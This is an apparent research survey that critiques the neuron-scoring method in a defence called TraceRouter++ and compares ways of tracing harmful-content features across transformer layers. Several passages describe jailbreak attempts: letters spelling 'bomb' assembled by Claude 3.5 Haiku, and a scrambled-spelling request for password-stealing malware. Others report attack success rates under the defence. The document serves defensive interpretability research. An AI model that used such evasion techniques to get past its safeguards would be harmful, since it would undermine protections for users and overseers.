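The feature influence score has two components, average positive activity and average change. Average positive activity is how often a neuron is positive multiplied by its mean value when positive, so being positive in 90% of cases with a mean of 2 gives the same result as being positive in 20% of cases with a mean of 9.

Three invented neurons show how the ranking works:

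| Neuron | f | μ | Δ | FIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| C | 0 | undefined | 0.6 | 0 |

If K is 1, the method selects neuron A because it is highly active, but most of that activity is unrelated to the sources. Zeroing the sources changes B and C six times as much as it changes A.

Neuron C scores zero because it is always negative. If C averages −2, reversing its sign would give f = 1, μ = 2 and a score of 1.2, which would rank it first. In a model such as LLaMA3, whose normalisation step depends only on squared values, reversing the sign of one residual-stream coordinate, along with all the weights that write to it or read from it, would leave the model's outputs exactly the same, but the score would rise from 0 to 1.2. So for these coordinates, FIS depends partly on a sign convention that has no effect on what the model does.

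Counting only positive values is a habit from older networks, whose MLP neurons could not have negative activations. In newer networks, they often can. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a neuron that reaches +2.76 on code full of comparisons and minus signs, and −4.53 on a sentence about something that did not happen until 1817. The second response is larger in magnitude, but E[max(a, 0)] would count it as zero.

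Negative values can also be essential to a model. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tests this on the values that enter the nonlinear step of the MLP. The researchers picked the roughly 1% of neurons whose values were distributed least like a bell curve and set only their negative values to zero. Accuracy on two grammar tests fell sharply in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and somewhat less in Qwen3 8B. The same change to randomly chosen neurons did little. When they instead chose the neurons closest to a bell curve, they had to change about half of all neurons to worsen Mistral's general text prediction by the same amount. These results cover grammar and MLP neurons, so they don't show that harmful content uses negative values, but they do show that a score shouldn't assume negative values carry no information.

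The method also can't find a neuron whose role is to become active when the harmful content is absent. If the sources keep a neuron below zero in the normal run and it becomes positive only when they are removed, its f is 0 and the method drops it.

The score also depends on the scale of a neuron's values. Multiplying them by a positive number c multiplies both ingredients by c and the score by c². If B's values were 1.5 times as large, it would have μ = 1.5, Δ = 0.9 and a score of 0.27, which would put it ahead of A. Neurons with large values therefore have an advantage over others in the same layer. Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation before scoring would remove this advantage. The general growth of activations with depth doesn't affect the rankings, because Shi and colleagues rank neurons only against others in the same layer.

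The absolute value in Δ discards the direction of the change. A neuron that falls from 1.0 to 0.4 when the sources are set to zero has the same Δ as one that rises from 1.0 to 1.6, although the sources were raising the first and lowering the second. The direction matters if some of the traced neurons help the model refuse. A neuron that rises by 0.6 on half the prompts and falls by 0.6 on the other half also has a Δ of 0.6, so the score can't distinguish a consistent effect from one that changes direction between prompts.

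Finally, FIS averages a neuron's positive activity and its change separately, then multiplies the two averages. Suppose a neuron has the value 4 on half the prompts and doesn't change there, while on the other half it moves from −1 to −3. Its average positive activity is 2 and its average change is 1, so its score is 2, even though it is never both positive and affected by the sources on the same prompt. Multiplying positive activity by change on each prompt and then averaging would give a score of zero.

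### What the score measures

FIS applies to individual neurons in the later layers. Only the onset layer has an autoencoder, so a high-scoring neuron at layer 10 has no label, and it may represent several concepts.

Scoring neurons has a practical advantage over scoring later features: Δ changes more smoothly, because a neuron's activation has no selection cut-off. In a Top-K autoencoder, a slight change in the input can push one feature below the cut-off and bring another in. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that, across five pairs of public Top-K autoencoders, zeroing one earlier feature changed which later features were selected in 74% to 89% of cases. An affected feature's strength typically moved 5.7 to 10.1 times as far as the score that decides its selection, because a feature that enters jumps from zero to near the cut-off.

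Each later neuron gets one score for the combined effect of all the sources, so the score can't be used to determine which source affected the neuron or which neurons in between passed the effect on. TraceRouter++ includes diagrams of trees branching from the onset layer to the last layers, but the written algorithm never scores the effect of one later neuron on another. Showing that a neuron at layer 5 affects one at layer 6 would require changing the first and measuring the second.

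FIS also doesn't measure harmful output, because its formula doesn't include what the model produces. Shi and colleagues nevertheless write that selecting neurons with high scores lets them reliably reconstruct the main pathways responsible for harmful content. Two later neurons with identical values of f, μ and Δ get equal scores even if the model uses one to write the steps of a dangerous recipe and the other to place commas. Methods such as attribution patching use gradients of the output to connect neurons to what the model produces. Even without gradients, Shi and colleagues could have recorded how much the probability of a harmful answer fell when they zeroed the sources. This would have taken almost no extra computation, since the second run already continues to the end of the model.

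The score also doesn't compare harmful prompts with harmless ones. Shi and colleagues subtract the harmless value when they select features, but they describe FIS as a score under harmful inputs and subtract nothing, so a neuron that is highly active on every kind of text keeps its full activity factor. Only Δ connects the neuron to the harmful features, and Δ depends on the effect of setting the source neurons to zero.

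### Zero as a replacement value

Setting a neuron to zero may not be equivalent to removing it, because the neuron may never have been zero during training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral, and lists several alternatives. Mean ablation substitutes the neuron's average over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation substitutes its value on a matched input, such as the harmless version of a harmful prompt. Optimal ablation substitutes the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions.

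One can split an activation into its average and its variation around that average, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does for attention heads. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Suppose a source neuron averages 5.0 on harmful prompts and 4.5 on harmless ones, and a later neuron receives 0.2 times its value. Zeroing the source changes the later neuron by 1.0, while setting the source to its harmless average changes the later neuron by 0.1. Nine-tenths of the Δ from zeroing would then be unrelated to whether the prompt was harmful.

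Massive activations are the extreme case. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reported that they hardly vary between inputs and behave like constants that the model relies on. Owen and colleagues repeated the test on many more models. They set the massive activations to zero or to their mean, and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. These are some of their results on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

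| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,440.82 | 7.26 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

In the first two models, zeroing a handful of values destroys the ability to predict text, while replacing them with their average has no measurable effect. These neurons therefore carry almost no information about the input, though zero ablation alone might suggest that they carry a great deal. In other models, such as Phi-4, zeroing does little harm. Shi and colleagues don't report whether their source neurons include any of these nearly constant ones. It would be a little surprising if they did, since values that hardly vary shouldn't differ much between harmful and harmless prompts.

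Large activations also affect the rest of the layer through normalisation. Before each part of a transformer reads the residual stream, the model divides the vector by a measure of its overall size, such as its root mean square. For the vector (6, 2, 2, 2), the root mean square is √12, or about 3.46, so each of the last three coordinates becomes about 0.58 after division. If the first coordinate is set to zero, the root mean square falls to √3, or about 1.73, and the last three become about 1.15. The next part of the model then receives twice the original value from those three neurons, although their activations before normalisation haven't changed. Some of Δ can therefore come from this rescaling rather than from what the source neuron represented.

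Shi and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They write that a rigorous analysis would resample activations to keep the model close to states it normally occupies, but that resampling takes a lot of computation. They defend zero ablation as a "highly tractable and empirically robust approximation".

The compute argument is not very convincing for this procedure. A full analysis with many resampled values per neuron would take a lot of compute, but the tracing stage could replace each source neuron with its average on harmless prompts, which would still take only two runs per prompt. TraceRouter++ already collects activations on harmless prompts for the neurons it modifies, including the sources, because its final stage needs them. Shi and colleagues don't report repeating the trace with another replacement value to check whether it selects the same neurons. The high DSR of the complete method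 shows that the selected neurons are useful for defence, but it doesn't show that the trace is accurate.

*Thinking Sparks!* offers some practical support for zeroing. It used zero ablation because, in preliminary experiments, the feasible versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of attention heads from another. However, it interpreted a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the component when it is removed completely.

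An unnatural state can also activate what *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls hidden pathways, which are units, directions or groups of units that are inactive on natural inputs but influence behaviour during an intervention. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) planted such pathways in pretrained language models, so that it was known which interventions relied on them. A test that held later units to the range seen in natural runs could identify interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test worked when the pathway caused unusual activity in individual units.

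The activity factor in FIS partly protects against hidden pathways. A later neuron that is never positive in normal runs scores zero, however strongly it reacts to the zeroed sources, so the traced path can't include it. But that neuron may still change other neurons that are normally active, and those changes count towards Δ. A hidden pathway can also be a direction spread over many active neurons, none of which looks unusual on its own.

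A control would help separate these effects. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) required the effect of zeroing five selected attention heads to exceed the effects of zeroing 1,000 random draws of heads, including draws matched by layer, on data not used for the selection. The five heads passed, but the evidence that they were specific to the task was not robust. The equivalent for FIS would be to repeatedly zero the same number of randomly chosen neurons at the onset layer and subtract the average change from Δ, which would remove the advantage of neurons that react to any damage.

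### Testing the three factors

Shi and colleagues tested whether the score needs all its factors. They rebuilt the traced path with every combination of frequency (f), strength (μ) and change (Δ), and measured the DSR of the complete TraceRouter++ method each time. The last two rows show randomly selected neurons and the model without a defence. All values are percentages.

| Score used to select neurons | LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
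|---|---|---|---|
| f · μ · Δ (full FIS) | 99.5 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| f · μ | 98.4 | 87.0 | 97.6 |
| f · Δ | 95.6 | 86.8 | 98.3 |
| μ · Δ | 93.2 | 92.4 | 96.3 |
| f alone | 98.6 | 63.4 | 97.7 |
| μ alone | 98.4 | 86.2 | 97.5 |
| Δ alone | 97.2 | 66.8 | 97.6 |
| Random selection | 62.8 | 51.0 | 84.7 |
| No defence | 63.2 | 49.0 | 82.2 |

The full score has the highest DSR on all three models. Since f · μ equals E[max(a, 0)] and involves no intervention on the sources, the difference between it and the full score shows what the causal term adds. The causal term adds 1.1 points on LLaMA3, 1.7 on Stable Diffusion and 12.4 on LLaVA. The standard deviations over five runs are at most 0.7 points for these rows.

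On LLaMA3, average positive activity alone accounts for 35.2 of the 36.3 points that the defence gains. Selecting neurons by frequency alone still reaches 98.6%, even though this rule uses almost no information about harm: a neuron that is positive on every input gets the maximum frequency score whatever it responds to. These results make it hard to argue, at least for this model, that the defence works because the zeroing experiment found the route that harmful content takes.

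The causal term looks better when we count the attacks that still succeed. On LLaMA3, 1.6% of attacks succeed with f · μ and 0.5% with the full score. On LLaVA, the rate falls from 13.0% to 0.6%. But the comparison may favour the full score somewhat, because Shi and colleagues tuned the width of the autoencoder for the complete method and don't report tuning any settings separately for the reduced scores.

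The best evidence that the causal term matters comes from LLaVA, where the full score also preserves ordinary ability best. Accuracy on the image-question test MMBench is 47.5% without a defence, 47.4% with the full score, 47.1% with f · μ and about 45% with each factor alone. On LLaMA3, f · μ keeps slightly more accuracy than the full score (71.4% against 71.1%), but the gap is within the variation between runs. Even on LLaVA, though, ranking by the change Δ alone gives 66.8%, far below the 86.2% for strength alone.

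Puzzlingly, some combinations score lower than their factors do alone. On LLaMA3, strength alone gives a DSR of 98.4% and change alone gives 97.2%, but their product gives 93.2%. Frequency and change also do worse together than either does separately. If each factor contributed different evidence about which neurons carry harm, we would expect pairs to do at least as well as single factors. The DSR may instead depend on how the chosen neurons interact with the final stage.

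The random selection shows that the choice of neurons matters. However, randomly chosen neurons are less active on average than neurons chosen for their activity, so this control can't separate the benefit of choosing active neurons from the benefit of choosing neurons causally linked to the sources. The algorithm as written also modifies the source neurons whichever score ranks the later neurons, so part of the success that all seven versions share could come from the source neurons.

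A better control would choose later neurons with the same average positive activity as the traced ones but a small Δ. On LLaMA3, the results for f and f · μ suggest that such neurons might defend the model nearly as well. On LLaVA they would probably do worse, and the gap would directly measure what the trace contributes.

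## Other ways to connect features across layers

The feature influence score (FIS) gives each later neuron a single unsigned number that doesn't depend on the model's final output. Researchers who want to know more usually train sparse autoencoders at several layers and look for links between their features. Some define a link by comparing the features' directions, some by finding features that fire together, and others by estimating how much one feature changes another. The choice of definition matters a lot for harmful content, because a model can turn its recognition of a dangerous request into something quite different, such as a refusal.

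### Matching features by direction

Every layer of a transformer adds to the same residual stream, so it makes sense to compare feature directions from different layers. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, take a feature with direction d at the output of a layer and find its closest match at an earlier point:

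match(d) = the earlier feature k with the largest d · dₖ

All directions have length 1, so this product is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The calculation uses only the autoencoders' weights, so it doesn't require running the model on any text.

Laptev and colleagues look for a feature's match in three places: the residual stream before the layer, the output of the layer's attention, and the output of its MLP. If only the earlier residual stream has a close match, the layer probably passed the feature on unchanged. If attention or the MLP has one too, the layer probably processed an existing feature. A feature that matches only attention or the MLP is "newborn", and one that matches nothing remains unexplained. They repeat this backwards through the model to build a flow graph, moving one layer at a time because meanings change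 too much between distant layers to match features directly.

To test whether a match reflects influence, researchers removed the matched feature from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and checked whether the later feature switched off. It did so much more often when they removed the best match than when they removed a random choice from the five best. So the similarity ranking contains causal information, at least between adjacent layers.

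The similarity between two features can still differ from the influence of one on the other. Suppose a "poison" feature at layer 5 has direction (1, 0), and the MLP of layer 6 responds to it by writing a "refusal" feature with direction (0, 1). The similarity is 0, although the first feature causes the second. The flow graph would list the refusal feature as newborn in the MLP and trace it no further back, because the method compares the layer's output with the MLP's output but never links the MLP's output to its input. Conversely, if a layer erases the poison direction and writes it again for an unrelated reason, the similarity is 1 although the influence is 0.

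Matching should therefore work best for a concept that persists through many layers. Laptev and colleagues used matching to suppress a theme, starting from ten features related to advanced physics. Editing the matched features at several layers removed the theme better than editing the original ten, and the result depended less on the strength of the edit. When they promoted a topic instead, editing several layers strengthened it but sometimes made the text less coherent.

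### One dictionary for many layers

Matching would be unnecessary if all layers shared one set of features. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single autoencoder on the residual stream of every layer, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example. They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on, since the residual stream preserves information.

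For a given token, a feature was often active at only one layer, and that layer differed from token to token. Lawson and colleagues measured this by treating a feature's strengths as a distribution over layers and computing the variance of that distribution. For example, if a feature fires only at layer 4 on one token and only at layer 8 on another, the variance for each token is 0. Over both tokens, the mean is layer 6 and each token is two layers away, so the variance is 4. In the models they tested, the variance for a single token was about 1 to 10% of the variance for the same feature over all tokens.

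So if a "violence" feature stops activating at layer 5, the model may still represent the concept through another feature, particularly since this autoencoder kept only 32 features per vector. Lawson and colleagues also tried first translating the layers' activations into more similar coordinate systems, and the results were qualitatively the same.

A crosscoder, a design that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, avoids the problem by giving each feature one strength for all layers. It computes that strength from the activations of every layer at once:

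zᵢ = ReLU(bᵢ + Σₗ eᵢ(l) · x(l))

x̂(l) = b(l) + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ(l)

Here x(l) is the activation vector at layer l, eᵢ(l) is the direction that feature i responds to at that layer, and dᵢ(l) is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. ReLU sets negative values to zero before a Top-K step. A crosscoder feature is active across layers by construction, but its strength may depend on only one of them.

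Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *fmxcoders* by hiding one layer at a time from the crosscoder and recording the relative change in each feature's strength. They then divided the sum of the changes by the largest one. Suppose hiding one of eight layers changes a feature by 90%, hiding three others changes it by 30% each, and hiding the rest has no effect. The result is 1.8 / 0.9 = 2, out of a maximum of 8, so the feature depends on the equivalent of two layers.

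In a standard crosscoder trained on eight layers of Pythia-410M, the average was about 2. The same ratio computed from the lengths of the directions dᵢ(l) was above 7, which would suggest that features spread over nearly all the layers. Judging a feature's reach from the decoder weights would therefore overestimate it badly.

Demou and colleagues changed the standard crosscoder in two ways. They built the weights for all layers from a smaller shared set of numbers, so that a feature's weights at different layers are no longer independent. They also hid each layer with 5% probability during training, while still requiring the crosscoder to reconstruct it. The shared weights alone left the average at about 2, but the two changes together roughly doubled it. For Gemma 2 2B, GPT-4o-mini judged 3,319 features in the new version to be semantic, compared with 405 in the standard crosscoder. Features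 that depended on many layers included one for US states and cities, while many that depended on a single layer detected digits or brackets.

But the version whose features spread most widely wasn't the most useful for classifying text. On Gemma 2 2B, the average F1 score on six classification tasks was 51.2 for the standard crosscoder, 81.9 with shared weights alone, and 73.0 with shared weights and some layers hidden during training. The main results come from one training run per model and only eight middle locations.

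A crosscoder could show that several layers represent the same harmful concept, but it can't show which layer passed the concept to which, because all the layers contribute to a single strength for each feature. Hiding a layer from the crosscoder doesn't help, since the model still runs as before. Lawson and colleagues considered a similar joint design and dropped it, partly because it made the flow of information between layers hard to study.

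### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define a feature's importance by its effect on the model's output. They choose a number m to measure the output and compare two inputs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Here m could be log P("are") − log P("is"). The indirect effect (IE) of a feature is the change in m when the model processes the first input but the feature takes the strength it has on the second:

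IE = m(first input, with a set to a′) − m(first input)

where a and a′ are the feature's strengths on the two inputs. An exact calculation needs a separate run for every feature. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from the gradient of m:

IE ≈ (∂m/∂a) · (a′ − a)

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many features there are. When there is no second input, Marks and colleagues set a′ to zero to estimate the effect of ablating the feature.

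Suppose a model receives a request for bomb-making instructions, and m is the log-probability of a first word that begins a compliant answer minus that of a word that begins a refusal. These invented values show what the estimate adds to a score like FIS:

| Feature | Strength a | Gradient ∂m/∂a | Estimated change in m at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 2 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Harmful request | 3 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
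| Punctuation | 6 | 0.01 | −0.06 |

Ablating the explosives feature makes compliance less likely, while ablating the harmful-request feature makes it more likely. The punctuation feature is the most active, but ablating it has almost no effect. FIS would not show whether a feature raises or lowers compliance, and it would be higher for more active features.

The gradient describes only small changes, so the estimate can be badly wrong for large ones. Suppose m stays at 0 until a feature reaches strength 1 and then rises one for one, and the feature moves from 0 to 3. The true effect is 2, but the gradient at the starting point is 0, so attribution patching gives 0. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two strengths. With ten points at 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 3, the gradient is 1 at seven of them, and the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1.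 (Marks and colleagues' written formula sums the gradients without dividing by the number of points. That makes every estimate ten times too large but doesn't affect the ranking.)

Marks and colleagues tested attribution patching on the small model Pythia-70M and found it accurate except in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where it underestimated the effects. For this reason, they used integrated gradients in their main experiments. The underestimates could matter for tracing harm, since the onset layer in Stable Diffusion's text encoder is also early.

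They estimate the effects of connections between features in a similar way and keep the features and connections above a threshold. The result is a circuit, and they judge it by how well the model performs when everything outside it takes its average value. Their faithfulness score is 0 when everything takes its average value and 1 when the circuit performs as well as the full model. On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because some of the nodes are whole error vectors, the part of an activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Still, TraceRouter traces neurons in much the same sense, as coordinates of activation vectors, so this result suggests that its paths may need many more units than paths built from features. (The contrary result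 of Arora and colleagues concerns MLP neurons.)

Marks and colleagues also showed that people can use such effects to change a model's behaviour. They trained a classifier to recognise professions from biographies in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. A person then looked through the influential features and removed those that seemed irrelevant to the task. The classifier's accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the accuracy of its output as a predictor of gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

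*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* reports a small study of harmful requests on Gemma-2-2b-it. It used three prompts that the model answered but was close to refusing. For a prompt about a laboratory experiment, the researchers found an "infectious disease" feature. When they strengthened it, the model refused, and its refusal was about infectious disease.

### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

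An ordinary autoencoder describes the activations at one point but not the computation that produced them. A transcoder learns to imitate an MLP by predicting the MLP's output from its input through a sparse set of features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer version, in which each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

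Replacing every MLP with these features gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, a replacement that matches the original only half the time can't be relied on to explain a particular answer.

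For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They add back the transcoder's errors as fixed terms, and they hold the attention patterns and the divisors used in normalisation at their original values. The output then matches the original exactly on that prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes linear:

edge from s to t = aₛ · wₛₜ

aₛ is the strength of the source feature, and wₛₜ adds up all the linear routes from its output directions to the direction that the target responds to. The sum of a feature's incoming edges is its value before the activation threshold. An invented "harmful request" feature might have these inputs:

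| Source | Strength | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bomb" | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| "how to make" | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "fiction" | 1.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Transcoder error | fixed | | 0.1 |

The edges add up to 1.5. If the threshold is 1, the feature fires with strength 1.5. Without the "bomb" input, the sum would be 0.3 and the feature would not fire.

A full graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They take the absolute values of the edges and scale each node's inputs to sum to 1. If A is the resulting table of edges, the influence over paths of every length is

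B = A + A² + A³ + …

In the example, "bomb" supplies 1.2 / 2.1, or 57%, of the input to the harmful-request feature. If that feature supplies half the input to the first word of a refusal, the path from "bomb" through it has an influence of 0.29. The default settings keep the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, which typically removes about 90% of the nodes. Pruning ignores whether an edge's weight is positive or negative, but the remaining edges keep their signs.

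The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies this method to a failed jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt spelled out the letters B, O, M and B and asked the model to put them together and explain how to make one. The model refused, and the researchers traced the first word of the refusal, "I", back through the graph. The model had assembled the letters into the word "bomb", which activated features for bombs and weapons. Those features activated others for harmful requests and refusals, which promoted the word "I". The graph gives a much clearer account than a list of high-scoring neurons because every step has a label and a direction, but this example explains a refusal rather than harmful output.

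Ameisen and colleagues also describe a case where the method failed. They asked the model for malware that steals passwords, using scrambled spelling and capitalization. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal features back to the request. They suggest that the transcoder predicts activations poorly on such unusual text. This is a serious limitation for tracing jailbreaks, many of which also use unusual text.

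Fixing the attention patterns also means that the graph shows attention moving information between words but doesn't explain why. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph linked the answer "B" to the letter "B" in the question but left out how the model identified 1945 as correct. TraceRouter's search for an onset layer relies on attention patterns, which an attribution graph takes as given. FIS has an advantage here because its second run recomputes attention after zeroing the sources, so the measured change includes their effect on attention in later layers.

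The graphs also show only active features unless someone adds others by hand. But a jailbreak may succeed because a refusal feature stays inactive, as the suppressed features found by Assogba and colleagues suggest. Ameisen and colleagues recommend comparing pairs of prompts and examining features that are active in at least one of them.

The replacement model may compute things differently from the original, so the researchers check their graphs by intervening on features in the original model. For pairs of features, the influence score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the later feature of ablating the earlier one. When they made the same change in both models, the results were fairly similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so long paths are less reliable than single steps.

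The preparation takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on one H100 data-centre chip for Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,844 hours for the 9B version. TraceRouter++ needs only seconds, but it gives far less information about the neurons it traces.

### Sparse regression between layers

Another approach is to predict the later features from the earlier ones. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, call their version CircuitLasso. They run the model on many inputs and collect the feature strengths at two layers in tables Z₁ and Z₂, with a row for each feature and a column for each observation. They then choose the coefficients A that minimise

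‖Z₂ − AᵀZ₁‖² + λ Σ |Aᵢⱼ|

The first term is the prediction error, and the second pushes most coefficients to zero. Each remaining coefficient is a signed link from an earlier feature to a later one. The method needs no model gradients or interventions. The order of the layers determines the direction of each link.

Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 17 small transformers with known circuits, using the models' own components instead of autoencoder features. They counted each difference between the recovered and true connections as an error. CircuitLasso had 3.16 errors on average and took 16.3 seconds per case. Attribution patching had 3.61 errors and took 33.7 seconds, while its integrated-gradients version had 2.98 and took 49.1 seconds. Most of CircuitLasso's errors were missing connections, not false ones. This is good evidence that the method is fast, but these models are much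 simpler than one that can refuse to answer a dangerous question.

For autoencoder features, the researchers show example circuits from GPT-2 small. A feature for words ending in "-self" continues through several layers, as one might hope. But the regression also links a feature for hunger and thirst at layer 11 to the "-self" feature at layer 12. Yin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation and suggest that the two often occur in the same training sentences.

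The same problem could easily affect harmful prompts. Suppose that in every harmful example, a weapons feature has strength 2, an instructions feature has strength 1, and a later refusal feature has strength 2, while all three are zero in the harmless examples. Either a coefficient of 1 from weapons or a coefficient of 2 from instructions then predicts refusal perfectly. The penalty favours the smaller coefficient, so the regression links refusal to weapons, even if the model uses only the instructions feature. More varied prompts would help, such as requests for harmless instructions and factual questions about weapons.

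Yin and colleagues also repeated the profession-classifier task. On Gemma-2-9B, their feature selection took 107.4 seconds and produced a classifier with 81.5% accuracy, while Marks and colleagues' method took 908.4 seconds and produced one with 77.1% accuracy. But this experiment uses features from a single layer, so it doesn't test whether the links between layers are correct.

### Why edits at several layers do not add up

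All the methods that use a separate autoencoder at each layer also learn many duplicate features, because much of the activation at layer 12, for example, is information that was already present at layer 6. Violence features found at both layers may therefore represent the same signal.

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, measured what happens when they replace the activations at several layers with the autoencoders' reconstructions. They compare the increase in the model's prediction error with the sum of the increases from replacing each layer alone:

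overinteraction = joint increase − sum of the separate increases

If replacing layer 6 raises the error by 0.3, replacing layer 12 raises it by 0.4, and replacing both raises it by 0.5, the overinteraction is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. On Pythia-1.4B, ordinary autoencoders had large negative overinteraction, especially when they kept few features. Replacing layers together raised the error much less than the sum of the separate increases, as one would expect if the replacements partly destroy the same information.

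Their residualised autoencoders remove the shared part before training. They fit a linear prediction, plus a constant, of the later layer's activation from the earlier one, and train the later autoencoder only on what the prediction misses:

r = h₂ − (A h₁ + c)

If the earlier layer predicts a value of 3 for some coordinate and the actual value is 3.4, the later autoencoder has to represent only the remaining 0.4. The method then adds the prediction to the autoencoder's output to reconstruct the full activation.

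This brought overinteraction on Pythia-1.4B much closer to zero when the autoencoders kept at least 80 features. On Gemma-2-9B, replacing activations at several layers during a run raised the prediction error by 0.743 to 1.093, depending on the spacing of the layers, compared with 1.591 to 2.371 for ordinary autoencoders. On Pythia-1.4B, however, ordinary autoencoders gave better predictions in this setting when they kept few features.

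Residualised features also tended to do worse on a test of removing an unwanted signal without damaging a useful one, which is close to what a defence against harmful content has to do. In the same test, Poduval and colleagues made a comparison that is perhaps more relevant to TraceRouter, between ablating the top n features overall and ablating the top n at each of four layers. Ablating at every layer gave lower average scores for both kinds of autoencoder at every sparsity level. It also removed four times as many features, so the extra layers may not be the only cause. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that removing a concept at every layer removes it more cleanly.

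TraceRouter changes neurons at the onset layer and in every layer after it, but FIS scores those neurons in an unedited model. Suppose a harmful signal of strength 1 would pass unchanged through three layers, and a defence halves it at each. Each edit alone removes 0.5, so the separate effects add up to 1.5, but together the edits remove only 0.875 and leave 0.125. If the defence subtracts a fixed 0.5 at each layer, each edit alone still removes 0.5, but the signal ends at −0.5. The combined effect depends on the type of edit, and a score computed before any of the edits can't predict it.

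### How the methods compare with FIS

In the table, an edge counts as measured only if the method gives a separate value for that particular pair of units. The costs exclude the time people spend interpreting the features.

| Method | What sends | What receives | Intervention | Sign | Edges measured | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIS | Source neurons at the onset layer, as a group | Each later neuron | Yes, sets the sources to zero | No | No, one score for all sources together | One autoencoder and two runs per prompt |
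| Feature matching | Feature at an earlier point | Feature at a layer's output | No, only in later tests | No | Similarity only | An autoencoder at each point, then no data |
| Multi-layer autoencoder | No separate sender | The same feature at other layers | No | No | No | About the same training as one autoencoder per layer |
| Crosscoder | All layers together | One shared feature | Only on the crosscoder's input, as a test | No | No | Joint training on all chosen layers |
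| Sparse feature circuit | Feature or error term | Later feature or the output | Estimated from gradients | Yes | Yes, estimated | Autoencoders at many points, plus forward and backward passes |
| Attribution graph | Feature, input token or error term | Later feature or output token | No, only in later tests | Yes, but pruning ignores it | Yes, within the local replacement model | Hundreds to thousands of chip-hours for Gemma 2, then backward passes for each prompt |
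| CircuitLasso | Earlier feature | Later feature or a prediction target | No | Yes | Yes, as regression coefficients | An autoencoder at each layer, one run per input and a regression |

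## Does harmful content travel along a path or sit in a few units?

TraceRouter changes neurons in many layers because Shi and colleagues believe that a change in one place isn't enough. They write that most earlier defences rely on a "locality hypothesis", the idea that a harmful concept sits in a few isolated neurons or features. They propose instead a path-level representation hypothesis, in which harmful meaning travels "through specific neural paths, rather than being determined by isolated components".

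The claims that harmful content travels along a path or sits in a few units are too vague to test. All the information that a transformer's later layers receive about a prompt passes through each earlier layer's activations, so replacing one whole layer's activations with those from a harmless prompt would always remove the harm. The locality hypothesis therefore needs the stronger claim that changing a small set of units in one layer nearly ends harmful output, even under attack, and barely affects responses to harmless prompts. Under the path-level hypothesis, no such set exists. A defence would have to change units in several layers, and these units would be linked, so that changing one changes the next.

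### What each hypothesis predicts

If harmful content is localized, suppressing the right unit ends the harmful output, and suppressing any other unit does little. Shi and colleagues predict that suppressing one unit will fail because adversarial prompts take "detour routes" around it. But the existence of a path doesn't imply that suppression will fail, because if harmful content travels along a single chain of units, suppressing the first one stops it completely.

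The prediction depends on how the units are connected. In this invented example, s and r are units in the onset layer, and m and n are units in a later layer. Without intervention, a harmful signal of total strength 1 reaches the output.

| Connections | Left after suppressing s | Left after suppressing m | Left after suppressing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only s carries the harm | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One chain: s to m to the output | 0 | 0 | 0 |
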